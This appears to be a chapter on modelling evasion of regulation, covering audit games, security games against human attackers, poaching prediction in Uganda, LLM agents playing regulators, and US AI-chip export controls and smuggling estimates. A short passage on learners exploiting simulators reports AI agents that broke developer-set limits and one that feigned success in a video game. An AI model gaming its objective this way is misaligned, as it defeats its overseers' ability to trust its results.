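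Regulators and large firms rarely know when their dealings will end, although a licence may expire and a failing company may have little future business to lose. A modeller can test whether a fixed deadline is producing the early behaviour in a simulation by lengthening the run or making its end random, then checking whether that behaviour changes.

### Learners that exploit the simulator

Modelers can let evaders learn how to behave instead of assuming it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated a small economy in which agents gathered materials, traded and built houses over ten tax years. They used reinforcement learning to train both the agents and a planner that set their income tax. Agents with high incomes learned to avoid tax without being programmed to, by shifting work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets.

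Suppose a tax takes 50% of the first 100 of yearly income and 20% of anything above that. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 70. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 40 and the uneven earner 70. Shifting income between years can therefore reduce tax under a schedule like the planner's, which had low rates above some high ones. Zheng and colleagues did not observe such shifting under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income.

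The agents had found a real weakness in the tax, and human taxpayers could use it too. But the simulator made it easier to exploit because its agents, unlike most people, did not tire faster when they crowded their work into one year. Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not ready for use as policy and that future work had to deal with gaps between simulation and reality. *LLM Economist* (2025) also treated tax design as a leader-follower game, but used language models to play people of limited rationality.

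Learners may also exploit faults that exist only in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Several of these systems broke limits that the developers had thought secure. In a video game, one agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations that let it feign success. Because the collection consists of striking cases, it does not show how often this happens.

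A simulator that predicts well can still have this problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's movements and is used to train walking controllers. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the network to new data, then tested the resulting controllers in a separate physics model. All 18 predicted movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed. The recorded walks Singh started from contained no falls. A simulator of firms that learns from official records has a similar gap, because the records omit undetected violations.

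### An evader who knows everything

Modellers who want to avoid naive evaders can make them too well informed instead. If the developer always knows which periods the agency will audit, it violates in all the others, never pays a fine and ignores how large the fine is. At an audit rate of 90%, it still violates in 10% of periods. Only constant inspection stops the violations, so every affordable policy looks useless in the model.

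Planning for near-best replies can have the same effect if the margin is too wide. By the formula above, a margin of δ = 30 requires the agency to audit every developer, and with a wider margin no audit rate is enough. The margin should reflect how far real evaders depart from their best choice.

Assuming that people know more about a rule than they do can also harm those who obey it, because they must do more to meet a stricter standard. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of models in which nobody spends more on a decision than it is worth, the perfect-response model leads to the rule that places the greatest burden on deserving people. If the model allows people to make small mistakes about the rule, the resulting standard is less strict.

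Field evidence also counts against the assumption that evaders know everything. In Chile, unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales, which could not have happened if vendors had known when inspectors were coming. To find out why a model predicts that enforcement won't deter evasion, a modeller can remove one piece of the evader's knowledge at a time. If deterrence returns when the developer no longer knows the inspection dates, the modeller can then check whether a real developer could learn them.

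### Tests for a modeller

The first test is to change each number in the model slightly. If the outcome jumps, the solution usually depends on a tie or on all evaders sharing one threshold. The test misses results that depend on the structure of the game. For instance, the paradox of penalties persists when the payoffs change slightly but disappears when the agency can commit. A modeller also has to check that behaviour has changed and not just its measurement. The fault in He's first simulation was that only the measurement had changed.

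The effect of one simplifying assumption can depend on another, so it helps to relax them in pairs. In the four-period cycle, developers are identical and the agency switches between two audit rates. Suppose instead that developers' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20, or that the audit rate rises linearly with the share of developers who violated in the last period, from 10% if none did to 40% if all did.

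| | Agency switches between two rates | Agency adjusts in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical developers** | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% |
| **Gains from 0 to 20** | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | Settles at 50% |

Making the developers varied reduces the swings, and making the agency adjust gradually has no effect by itself, but the two changes together end the cycle. A modeller who tested only one change at a time would have concluded that the cycle was robust.

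Another test is to hold the agency's policy fixed and look for a better reply by developers. Developers in the cycle gain 6 on average from violating in the first period, lose 6 in the second and comply in the other two, so their net gain is zero. A developer that noticed the pattern would violate only in the first and fourth periods, when the audit rate is 10%, and gain 3 per period on average. The cycle therefore depends on developers never noticing a simple pattern. If all of them noticed, the violation rate would alternate between 100% and 0%, because the agency would still follow its mechanical rule.

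Computers can run this search on both sides at once. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) describes a simulation by Hemberg and co-authors in which tax evasion and audit policies adapt to each other. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists several faults of such searches. If one side becomes much stronger, the other stops improving. Either side may learn to beat only some opponents, or lose the ability to beat earlier ones. The two sides may also cycle through the same strategies. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) says this is more likely when strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A cycle in the output may therefore come from the search method. Testing each new policy against a stored set of earlier evaders shows whether it is better or only the next step in a cycle.

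Finally, the simulator needs to be tested against behaviour that its author did not use to build it. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), which deals with simulated users of recommendation systems, proposes checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, whether simulated and real behaviour have similar distributions, and whether simulated users respond sensibly to specific changes. For an enforcement model, one such check would be to simulate a past change in inspections, such as Chile's switch to unpredictable visits, and compare the predicted fall in violations with the measured one.

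## Modelling evaders who err, differ and lack information

In the all-or-nothing example, every developer switched at the same audit rate. The simplest repair is to let them gain different amounts. If gains range evenly from 0 to 20 and the fine F is 40, a developer violates when its gain g exceeds 40q. The share of developers that violates is then

v = 1 − 40q/20 = 1 − 2q,

which is 80% at an audit rate of 10% and 20% at a rate of 40%.

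To use this model, an agency has to know how gains vary as well as their average. Suppose it audits 20% of developers and estimates that 60% violate. That estimate fits an industry in which gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20, but it also fits one in which 60% of developers gain 10 and the rest gain nothing. If the agency audited 30%, violation would fall to 40% in the first industry and to zero in the second. The agency therefore needs to estimate violation rates at two or more audit rates, including violations that ordinary audits miss.

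### Choices that contain mistakes

Quantal response keeps developers identical but lets them make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The chance that a developer violates is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(g − qF))),

where λ measures how sharply it responds to money. At λ = 0 it tosses a coin, and as λ grows it approaches the best response. With g = 10, F = 40 and λ = 0.5, the chance of a violation is 73% at an audit rate of 20% and 27% at 30%.

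The value of λ depends on the size of the stakes. If the gain and the fine were both ten times as large and λ stayed at 0.5, the chance of a violation at a 20% audit rate would exceed 99.9%. An estimate of λ from small firms may therefore be useless for large ones.

Exactly the same curve can arise if developers never err but their gains vary, following a particular bell-shaped distribution around 10. The formula then gives the share of developers that violate. Distinguishing the two explanations requires records of the same developers over several years, because industry totals are the same under both. If gains differ, the same developers keep violating and the agency can concentrate on them, whereas if identical developers make random mistakes, a past violation does not help predict who will violate next.

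Mistakes also change the best audit rate. Suppose again that an inspection costs the agency 1, a catch earns it 5 and each violation causes harm of 5. The table gives the agency's total payoff for 100 developers that each gain 10 from violating.

| Audit rate | Developers never err | Developers err (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | −26 | −193 |
| 45% | −45 | −50 |

The higher rate costs the agency 19 if developers turn out to be perfectly rational and saves it 143 if they err.

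In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) describe planning for an erring opponent as insurance of this kind. They simulated attacks on computer networks in which the defender sets up decoys. The plan made for an erring attacker beat the plan made for a perfect one in all 144 cases where the defender had misjudged the attacker, and under all 25 sets of game parameters. The gains ranged from 46% to 175%.

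Rahman and colleagues had expected the better plan to spread decoys over more targets, but for moderately rational attackers the two plans were nearly identical. The difference in value came from ties between targets that were equally attractive to the attacker. The conventional calculation was based on the attacker choosing whichever tied target was best for the defender. An erring attacker picks each tied target equally often, so the plan's value is the average of the defender's payoffs across them. In one game, nine targets tied, with payoffs to the defender from −63.1 to −91.7, and the conventional calculation overstated the plan's value by about 17.

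Moving slightly off the tie hardly helps against such an attacker. At λ = 0.5, making one target better for him by 0.1 makes him only 5% more likely to choose it over another. A moderately confused attacker did the most damage, more than a flawless one. All of the attackers were simulated, so these results show the danger of relying on ties but reveal little about real hackers.

### What attackers pay attention to

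Most tests of these models with people use security games, in which a defender with too few guards protects several targets. The attacker sees the chance x that guards cover each target, then attacks one. He receives a reward R if it is unguarded and a penalty P, a negative number, if it is guarded. In the quantal response model, he chooses target t with probability

e^(λU_t) / (sum of e^(λU_j) over all targets j),

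where U = xP + (1 − x)R is the target's expected value to him.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that people use a cruder calculation. Their subjective-utility version replaces U with a weighted sum,

w₁x + w₂R + w₃P,

and sets λ to 1. They estimated the weights from 33 people who each played ten games with eight targets and three guards, and obtained −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, ten more percentage points of coverage cut the odds of an attack on a target by 63%. It takes about 2.7 more points of reward to cancel that effect.

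They then compared the predictions with people's choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. The predictions passed a statistical test of fit in 51% of these sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. A version with two more weights, for the defender's own payoffs, passed in only 44%. Passing means only that the data did not clearly contradict the model, and a model passes more easily when few people play each game.

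The weighted sum also implies, oddly, that a heavier penalty makes a target less attractive even if no guard ever goes there. The formula may predict well within the range of the experiments and still mislead an agency that wants to know whether fines can replace audits.

People may also misjudge the probability itself. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe experiments in which the estimated weight on coverage came out positive, as if people were attracted to guards. In fact, they chose targets with moderate to very low coverage. To correct the error, researchers replaced each probability p with a perceived one,

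f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Values of γ above 1 fit the data better, which means that people underrate low and medium risks and overrate high ones. Prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, predicts the reverse. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also finds that people weigh probabilities in a way that contradicts prospect theory.

Another bias, anchoring, pulls people's estimates towards treating all outcomes as equally likely. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, write the perceived probability as

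q(1 − δ) + δ/n,

where n is the number of possible outcomes and δ the strength of the bias. With two outcomes, audit or no audit, and δ = 0.5, a developer perceives a 20% audit rate as 35% and complies in the running example. Under the other formula, with δ = 1 and γ = 2, it perceives the same rate as 6% and violates. An agency that picks the wrong bias can therefore do worse than one that assumes none.

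Żychowski and Mańdziuk note that researchers do not agree on which bias describes people best. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reports earlier experiments in which a plan based on anchoring did best against people who had seen only a limited sample of the defender's behaviour. Żychowski and Mańdziuk avoid choosing a bias by training a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from past results. They used 5,000 training examples per game, with randomly varied defender plans and simulated opponents, and few enforcement agencies could collect similar data.

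### Fitted models against robust plans

Robust planning limits the damage from unexpected behaviour without trying to predict that behaviour. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), by Pita, John and colleagues, proposes a method called MATCH. If the attacker departs from his best choice, MATCH limits the defender's extra loss to β times what the attacker gives up. Suppose the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 2 when the attacker chooses his best target, and the attacker would gain 2.5 from another target. Choosing the second target means giving up 0.5, so with β = 1 the defender may lose at most 2.5 from that attack. Setting β to zero protects against the worst case, and a very large β gives the same plan as assuming a perfect attacker.

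Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against a plan based on quantal response, with 363 online participants who played 8,823 games. In 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and worse in 6. The quantal response model failed the test of fit in 83. When they re-estimated λ for 15 of the sets where MATCH had done better, the values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, MATCH still did better in 8 sets and did worse in none.

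Nguyen and colleagues re-examined the question with their subjective-utility model. The table gives the number of payoff sets in which each kind of plan did significantly better. The first row comes from Pita's experiment and the rest from Nguyen's.

| Fitted model and opponents | Fitted model better | No clear difference | Robust plan better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
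| Subjective utility, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Same, but the robust plan also uses subjective utility and a tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The fitted model lost most of its advantage once the robust plan used the same information about what people value. That information seems to have mattered more than whether a plan predicted attackers or guarded against them. Nguyen and colleagues also picked payoffs for which the competing plans differed, so their results probably exaggerate how much the choice of plan matters in an average game.

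The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77. Even so, the subjective-utility plan beat the plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19. This is the best evidence that such models also apply to skilled opponents, although the experts were playing an unfamiliar game alone, whereas a company can take months over a decision and pay advisers to check it.

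### Short memories and few steps of reasoning

Developers may also make sensible choices based on too little information. Suppose each developer estimates the audit rate from its last ten reporting periods. If the agency audits 26% of the time, just above the 25% threshold, a developer has about a 50% chance of seeing two audits or fewer, in which case it estimates the rate at 20% or less and violates. At an audit rate of 40%, the chance of this mistake falls to 17%. To use such a model, an agency needs to know how far back developers look and whether they learn from each other's audits.

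In limited-depth models, people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. In the running example, a level-1 developer expects audits half the time and complies. A level-2 developer also complies, because it expects the agency to audit everyone, which is the best reply to developers who violate at random. A level-3 developer violates, because it expects the agency not to audit developers it believes will comply. Since one more step of reasoning can turn compliance into violation, an agency would have to know how many developers take that step.

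In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) combined both ideas in a game between a ranger and a poacher. Each round, both choose a site. The poacher gains a point if he finds a rhino there and loses a point if he meets the ranger. Each simulated player remembers a limited number of its opponent's visits and chooses the site that looks best on that record.

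Some apparent mistakes helped the simulated poacher. When he gave extra weight to the places where he had been caught, his average score in one setting rose from 0.098 to 0.205. The ranger tended to return to places where she had met him, so overreacting to a capture kept him away from her.

Liu and Halpern also had 94 people play the poacher in two games of 100 rounds each. Most people visited sites roughly in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino. Liu and Halpern call them level-1 players, but strictly, a level-1 player would assume the ranger moves at random and always visit the site where a rhino is most likely. A simulated poacher that remembered only two visits went to each site about as often as these people did.

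The simulation was much worse at predicting what people would do next. The table shows how often poachers returned to the same site in the following round.

| Poacher | After being caught | After finding nothing | After catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| Simulated, remembers 2 visits and overweights captures | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| Simulated, remembers 10 visits | 43% | 85% | 92% |

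This model might work well for dividing an agency's annual budget among sites, but an agency that used it to decide where to go the day after a capture would often go to the wrong place.

### Developers with a wrong picture of enforcement

More experience does not help developers if they misunderstand how enforcement works. Suppose the agency audits 10% of ordinary reports and 50% of suspicious ones, and a violation always makes a report look suspicious. Violating then carries an expected fine of 20, so a developer that knew the rule would comply. But suppose developers believe the audit rate is the same whatever they do. A developer that always complies sees a rate of 10% and decides to violate, while one that always violates sees 50% and decides to comply. If it violates 37.5% of the time, it sees an average rate of 25%, which makes violating and complying seem equally good.

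This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a wrong model, adopts the version of it that best fits what the player observes, and does what seems best under that version. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) uses the concept to study the defence of computer networks. In the example, the agency could end the violations without conducting more audits by explaining that suspicious reports are more likely to be audited.

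Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured what people infer about enforcement they cannot see. In a preregistered experiment, 675 people played once in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. A second, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher chances costing more. Depending on the version of the experiment, the enforcer, the third player or a computer choosing at random set the fine at 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points.

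Potential thieves saw the fine but not the chance of detection. Before deciding, they stated the chance they expected at each possible fine, and could earn money for a correct answer. They might take a high fine as a sign of strict enforcement, or reason that an agency with high fines can save on monitoring.

Enforcers chose more monitoring at higher fines when a person had set the fine, but not when the computer had. In all three versions, thieves on average expected almost the same chance of detection at every fine. But about 34% of thieves expected more monitoring at higher fines, 33% expected less, 20% expected no change and the rest had no clear pattern. A model with one typical offender who ignores the fine when judging the risk would therefore match the average but describe only a fifth of thieves.

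Friehe and colleagues express a partly wrong belief as

believed detection = λ × actual detection + (1 − λ) × a default level,

where λ, between 0 and 1, now measures how closely beliefs follow reality. Estimating it requires data on both beliefs and actual monitoring, which few agencies collect.

Higher fines still reduced theft. The result for enforcers is less certain, because only four groups had a fine of 1,900 that a person had chosen. It also does not refute Tsebelis, in whose model the police inspect less when fewer people offend, because these enforcers chose once, without seeing any thefts. The finding about beliefs matters more for deterrence. If people do not expect monitoring to fall when fines rise, a higher fine can deter them until they learn from experience that audits have become rarer.

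### Predicting poachers in Uganda

Field data also leave out the violations that the agency doesn't find. *CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models poaching using 12 years of ranger records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. One part of the model estimates the chance of an attack from past attacks, patrols, animal density and terrain, and the other estimates the chance that rangers notice an attack. For example, if rangers patrol a grid square half the time and find half of the snares when they are there, they detect a quarter of the attacks. Earlier subjective-utility models assumed that rangers saw every sign of poaching and that poachers' past activity had no effect on their later choices.

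A year later, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) divided the park into 2,522 squares of one square kilometre and compared 41 models on records from 2003 to 2015. Decision trees, a much simpler method that sorts squares through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted attacks significantly better than CAPTURE. A combination of the best classifiers scored 3.5 times as high as CAPTURE, and three attempts to repair CAPTURE failed.

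CAPTURE sometimes predicted that attacks were almost certain in 80% of the squares. Kar and colleagues suggest that it had learned to predict what rangers would find rather than where poachers would go. If rangers find snares in 20% of squares, poachers may have attacked only those squares and left every snare in plain view, or attacked 80% of squares and hidden their snares in three-quarters of them. Rangers' findings would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires separate evidence on how many snares rangers miss.

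Rangers then tested the new system for a month. They made ten times as many finds as the historical average and confiscated a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares before poachers could set them. The test had no comparison group, so some of the increase may reflect more careful searching or a busy month. It also showed only that the system could locate poaching, not how poachers would respond if rangers kept following its advice. Poachers could move elsewhere, which could make the predictions out of date.

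### Language models as regulators and developers

Some researchers model the evader with a language model instead of equations. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a regulator, an AI developer and a user. The developer could comply or build an unsafe product, the regulator could enforce the rules or be lenient, and the user could trust the product or refuse it. Complying reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5, and punishment reduced it by 1.5. If the user trusted the product, the developer therefore did better by building an unsafe one when the chance of enforcement was below one third.

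The researchers ran the game with GPT-4o and with Mistral Large, and the two models often disagreed. In one version, the user could make trust depend on the regulator's reputation. When this version was played for a single round, GPT-4o's users tended to trust, its developers to comply and its regulators to enforce. Mistral's agents mostly did the opposite. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while Mistral's agents cooperated less at first and then recovered. When the researchers gave one of the agents a personality, such as "risk-averse" for the user, both models mostly produced distrust and violation.

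These agents are poor evidence about firms. The payoffs were the same for both models, so the opposite results came from the models, not the incentives. Buscemi and colleagues compared the agents with predictions from game theory, not with the conduct of any company. They hypothesise that the agents may partly reflect what their training data contain about real regulators and developers. Running the same game with neutral names, such as players A, B and C, would help to test this.

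The study is more relevant to another question Buscemi and colleagues raise, which is how AI agents would behave if organisations used them to help make decisions about regulation. Language models could also suggest evasion methods that a modeller had overlooked. But before using the models to predict violation rates, researchers would need to show that the models reproduce results from real inspections that were not in their training data.

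### When evaders adapt to the model

The main objection to fitted models is that they describe how evaders responded to past enforcement. Suppose an agency correctly estimates λ = 0.5 and a gain of 10, and predicts a violation rate of 27% at an audit rate of 30%. If developers then learn to hide half their violations from auditors at no cost, the expected fine falls from 12 to 6 and the violation rate rises to 88%. The estimates of λ and the gain are still right, but the prediction is wrong because the model doesn't account for developers' new ability to hide violations.

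The laboratory experiments comparing fitted and robust plans hardly address this objection, because participants had little chance to study a plan and adapt to it. Even without adaptation, the weights changed with the setting. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of targets from eight to 24, the weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29. De Nittis and Trovò describe a method that can learn attackers' preferences from their responses to only three defender plans, but it assumes that attackers do not adapt. They also describe a model, SHARP, in which attackers return to the kinds of target where they succeeded and avoid those where they failed. SHARP represents one form of learning, but not the invention of new ways to evade.

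Worst-case planning needs less data, but it can waste most of an agency's budget. Suppose that 99 developers gain 10 from violating and one gains 36. Deterring all of them requires an audit rate just above 90%. An audit rate of 26% deters the 99 and saves 64 inspections, but allows one violation. The extra inspections are worth their cost if that violation does harm of 100 but not if it does harm of 5, so the case for worst-case planning depends on how much harm a single violation can do.

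A robust plan can also fail when evaders adapt. MATCH protects the defender against an attacker's poor choices among known targets with known payoffs, but it does not cover new methods of evasion. Similarly, if an agency inspects only where its model predicts violations and evaders move elsewhere, it finds fewer violations and may conclude that it has deterred them. Making some inspections at random, whatever the model predicts, gives the agency a chance to notice the change and data to re-estimate the model.

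## AI developers and chip buyers under compute rules

A buyer in a restricted country may evade limits on AI computing power by obtaining chips it is not allowed to have, and a developer may evade them by using lawfully bought chips for an undeclared training run. Most of the evidence concerns buyers, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and smugglers have kept supplying buyers there.

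### Four years of chip export controls

The agency in this case is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The table lists the main changes to its rules. Entries up to 2025 follow *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The May 2026 entry follows Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

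| Date | Change in the rules | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls cover advanced chips with certain characteristics | Analysts judge in late 2023 that smuggling is still small but will grow |
| October 2023 | Controls become tighter and broader | Nvidia sells China the H20, a chip designed to comply; in 2024 reporters find widespread smuggling of banned chips |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence too | Smugglers move over $1 billion of AI chips by July |
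| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction | Demand for smuggled chips appears to fall, but China then restricts H20 imports |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences | Officials dispute whether there had ever been a gap |
| November 2026 | Licences cover five more countries and remote use of chips | Data centres already serving Chinese companies get 90 days to obtain a licence |

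Chinese companies have obtained chips and computing power in several ways. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists two kinds of smuggling as most likely: shell companies in other countries buy small lots from resellers, or front companies operating as cloud providers buy large lots and pass on part of them. Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal before November 2026 and therefore avoidance rather than evasion.

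The H20 episode suggests that a rule can change how much a violation is worth, which the running example leaves out. Suppose a smuggled chip is worth 10 to a buyer and the best legal chip is worth 8. The buyer then gains only 2 by smuggling, so a fine of 40 deters it if the probability of detection is above 5%. If the government also bans the legal chip, the gain rises to 10 and the probability of detection must be above 25%. The stricter rule therefore needs more enforcement to get the same compliance. The smuggling after April 2025 fits this account, but the most sought-after smuggled chip in those months was Nvidia's new B200, which would have raised demand for smuggled chips anyway.

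The same reasoning applies to rented chips, since a ban on renting makes smuggling more attractive. A ban also deprives the US government of some information. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), unregulated cloud access gives the government insight into the activities of Chinese technology companies. That insight was limited, however. In June, CNAS (2026) pointed out that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government.

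The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts the renting of computing power by controlling exports of advanced chips for data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, and it requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

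The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If each carried out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so a customer cannot stay below the limit just by spreading its work among them. Much therefore depends on what counts as a link, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on that point.

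The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an above-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS seems to expect diversion to move to other countries, because the Commerce Secretary can add more countries and the department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule does not set out the evidence against each of the five countries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these are the main diversion routes or only the ones that investigators have already found.

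The sequence resembles the race Doran describes in sanctions. To distinguish it from a series of one-time adjustments, one would need to know how much smuggling there was before and after each change.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% interval for the estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

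The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from allegations, in indictments and press investigations, that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were diverted from legal supply. Two cases that no court has yet decided make up about 90% of this total: a US indictment of several Supermicro employees, and press reports of missing chips at a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling.

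The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the assumed detection rate. Suppose the known cases brought chips equal to 130,000 H100s into China. The total would be about 160,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 520,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.3 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. No one has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI bases its assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

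The second calculation estimates resale inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 and the resale method 700,000.

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of its own figures with those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The interval is for the number of chips.

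| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | 90% interval | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale calculation follows the CNAS method. All three also rely on much of the same reporting. CNAS made one separate check, finding 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

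Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have studied how to detect chip smuggling but rely on others' estimates of how much occurs. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), CSET's Jacob Feldgoise says that the more than ten known schemes are a minimum, and that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. Epoch AI is more cautious about treating the known schemes as a minimum because some allegations may prove wrong.

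Detected cases can't reliably show whether smuggling is rising. If smugglers moved 200,000 chips in one year and investigators found 20% of them, they would count 40,000. If smuggling fell to 120,000 chips the next year and investigators found 40%, they would count 48,000. Cases also become public long after the events, and one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments.

The overlap between two independent lists of smuggled chips would give a better estimate of the total. Suppose investigators trace 100,000 chips leaving legal supply and 60,000 on sale in China, and 15,000 serial numbers appear on both lists. The first list then includes a quarter of the chips on the second, which suggests that it includes about a quarter of all smuggled chips and that the total is about 400,000. The public evidence doesn't allow this calculation, because nobody knows how many of the chips that reporters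 saw on sale also appear in the diversion cases. Even with serial numbers, the method would underestimate the total if large shipments were more likely to appear on both lists.

### Whether the penalties deter smugglers

BIS also needs to know the detection rate to judge whether its penalties deter smuggling. CNAS puts the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at about $140 million, an average of $47 million each, and says that several cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. With a gain of $47 million and a fine of $200 million, the deterrence threshold is a detection probability of about 23%.

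Epoch AI's assumption of 25% would be just enough if every detected smuggler paid the penalty. If US courts could not reach half of them, the threshold would be 47%. CNAS notes that smuggling US technology to China has rarely led to penalties. The 25% is also a share of computing power, not the chance of catching a particular smuggler, which may be much lower for small operators.

BIS has limited means to raise that chance. Its annual budget for export enforcement is about $55 million, less than half the profits from the three cases. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to increase the agency's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million.

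One proposal is to require checks on where chips are after export. CSET's researchers reviewed five kinds of check and found that only two were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspection, and measuring how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay.

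According to Tavenner, the researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. That ranking could change if smugglers learned to defeat one method more easily than the other, as the Chilean fish vendors learned which excuses inspectors accepted. The researchers recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. They expect location checks to make smuggling more expensive but say nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

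### Finding training that nobody declared

A developer that owns or rents chips legally may instead be tempted to hide a large training run. Suppose a large model is worth 6 more to it than a small one, complying with the rules for large models costs 3, and the fine for hiding a run is 40. Declaring the run leaves the developer with 3, and hiding it brings 6 − 40p, where p is the chance of detection. The developer therefore declares the run if p is above 7.5%. If the rules banned large runs altogether, obeying would gain the developer nothing, and the threshold would double to 15%. Disclosure rules are easier to enforce than bans because a developer that obeys them can still have its large model.

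Even 7.5% may be hard to reach without independent measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures and set up no technical means of checking them. The review covers 20 possible mechanisms and draws on a game-theoretic analysis of compute governance by RAND, a US research organisation. That analysis proposes using the mix of instructions a chip carries out as a sign of AI work. It also notes that identity checks on customers rely on information about who the user is and what the user intends, rather than on a compute threshold, so they could still be useful if better algorithms made the threshold obsolete.

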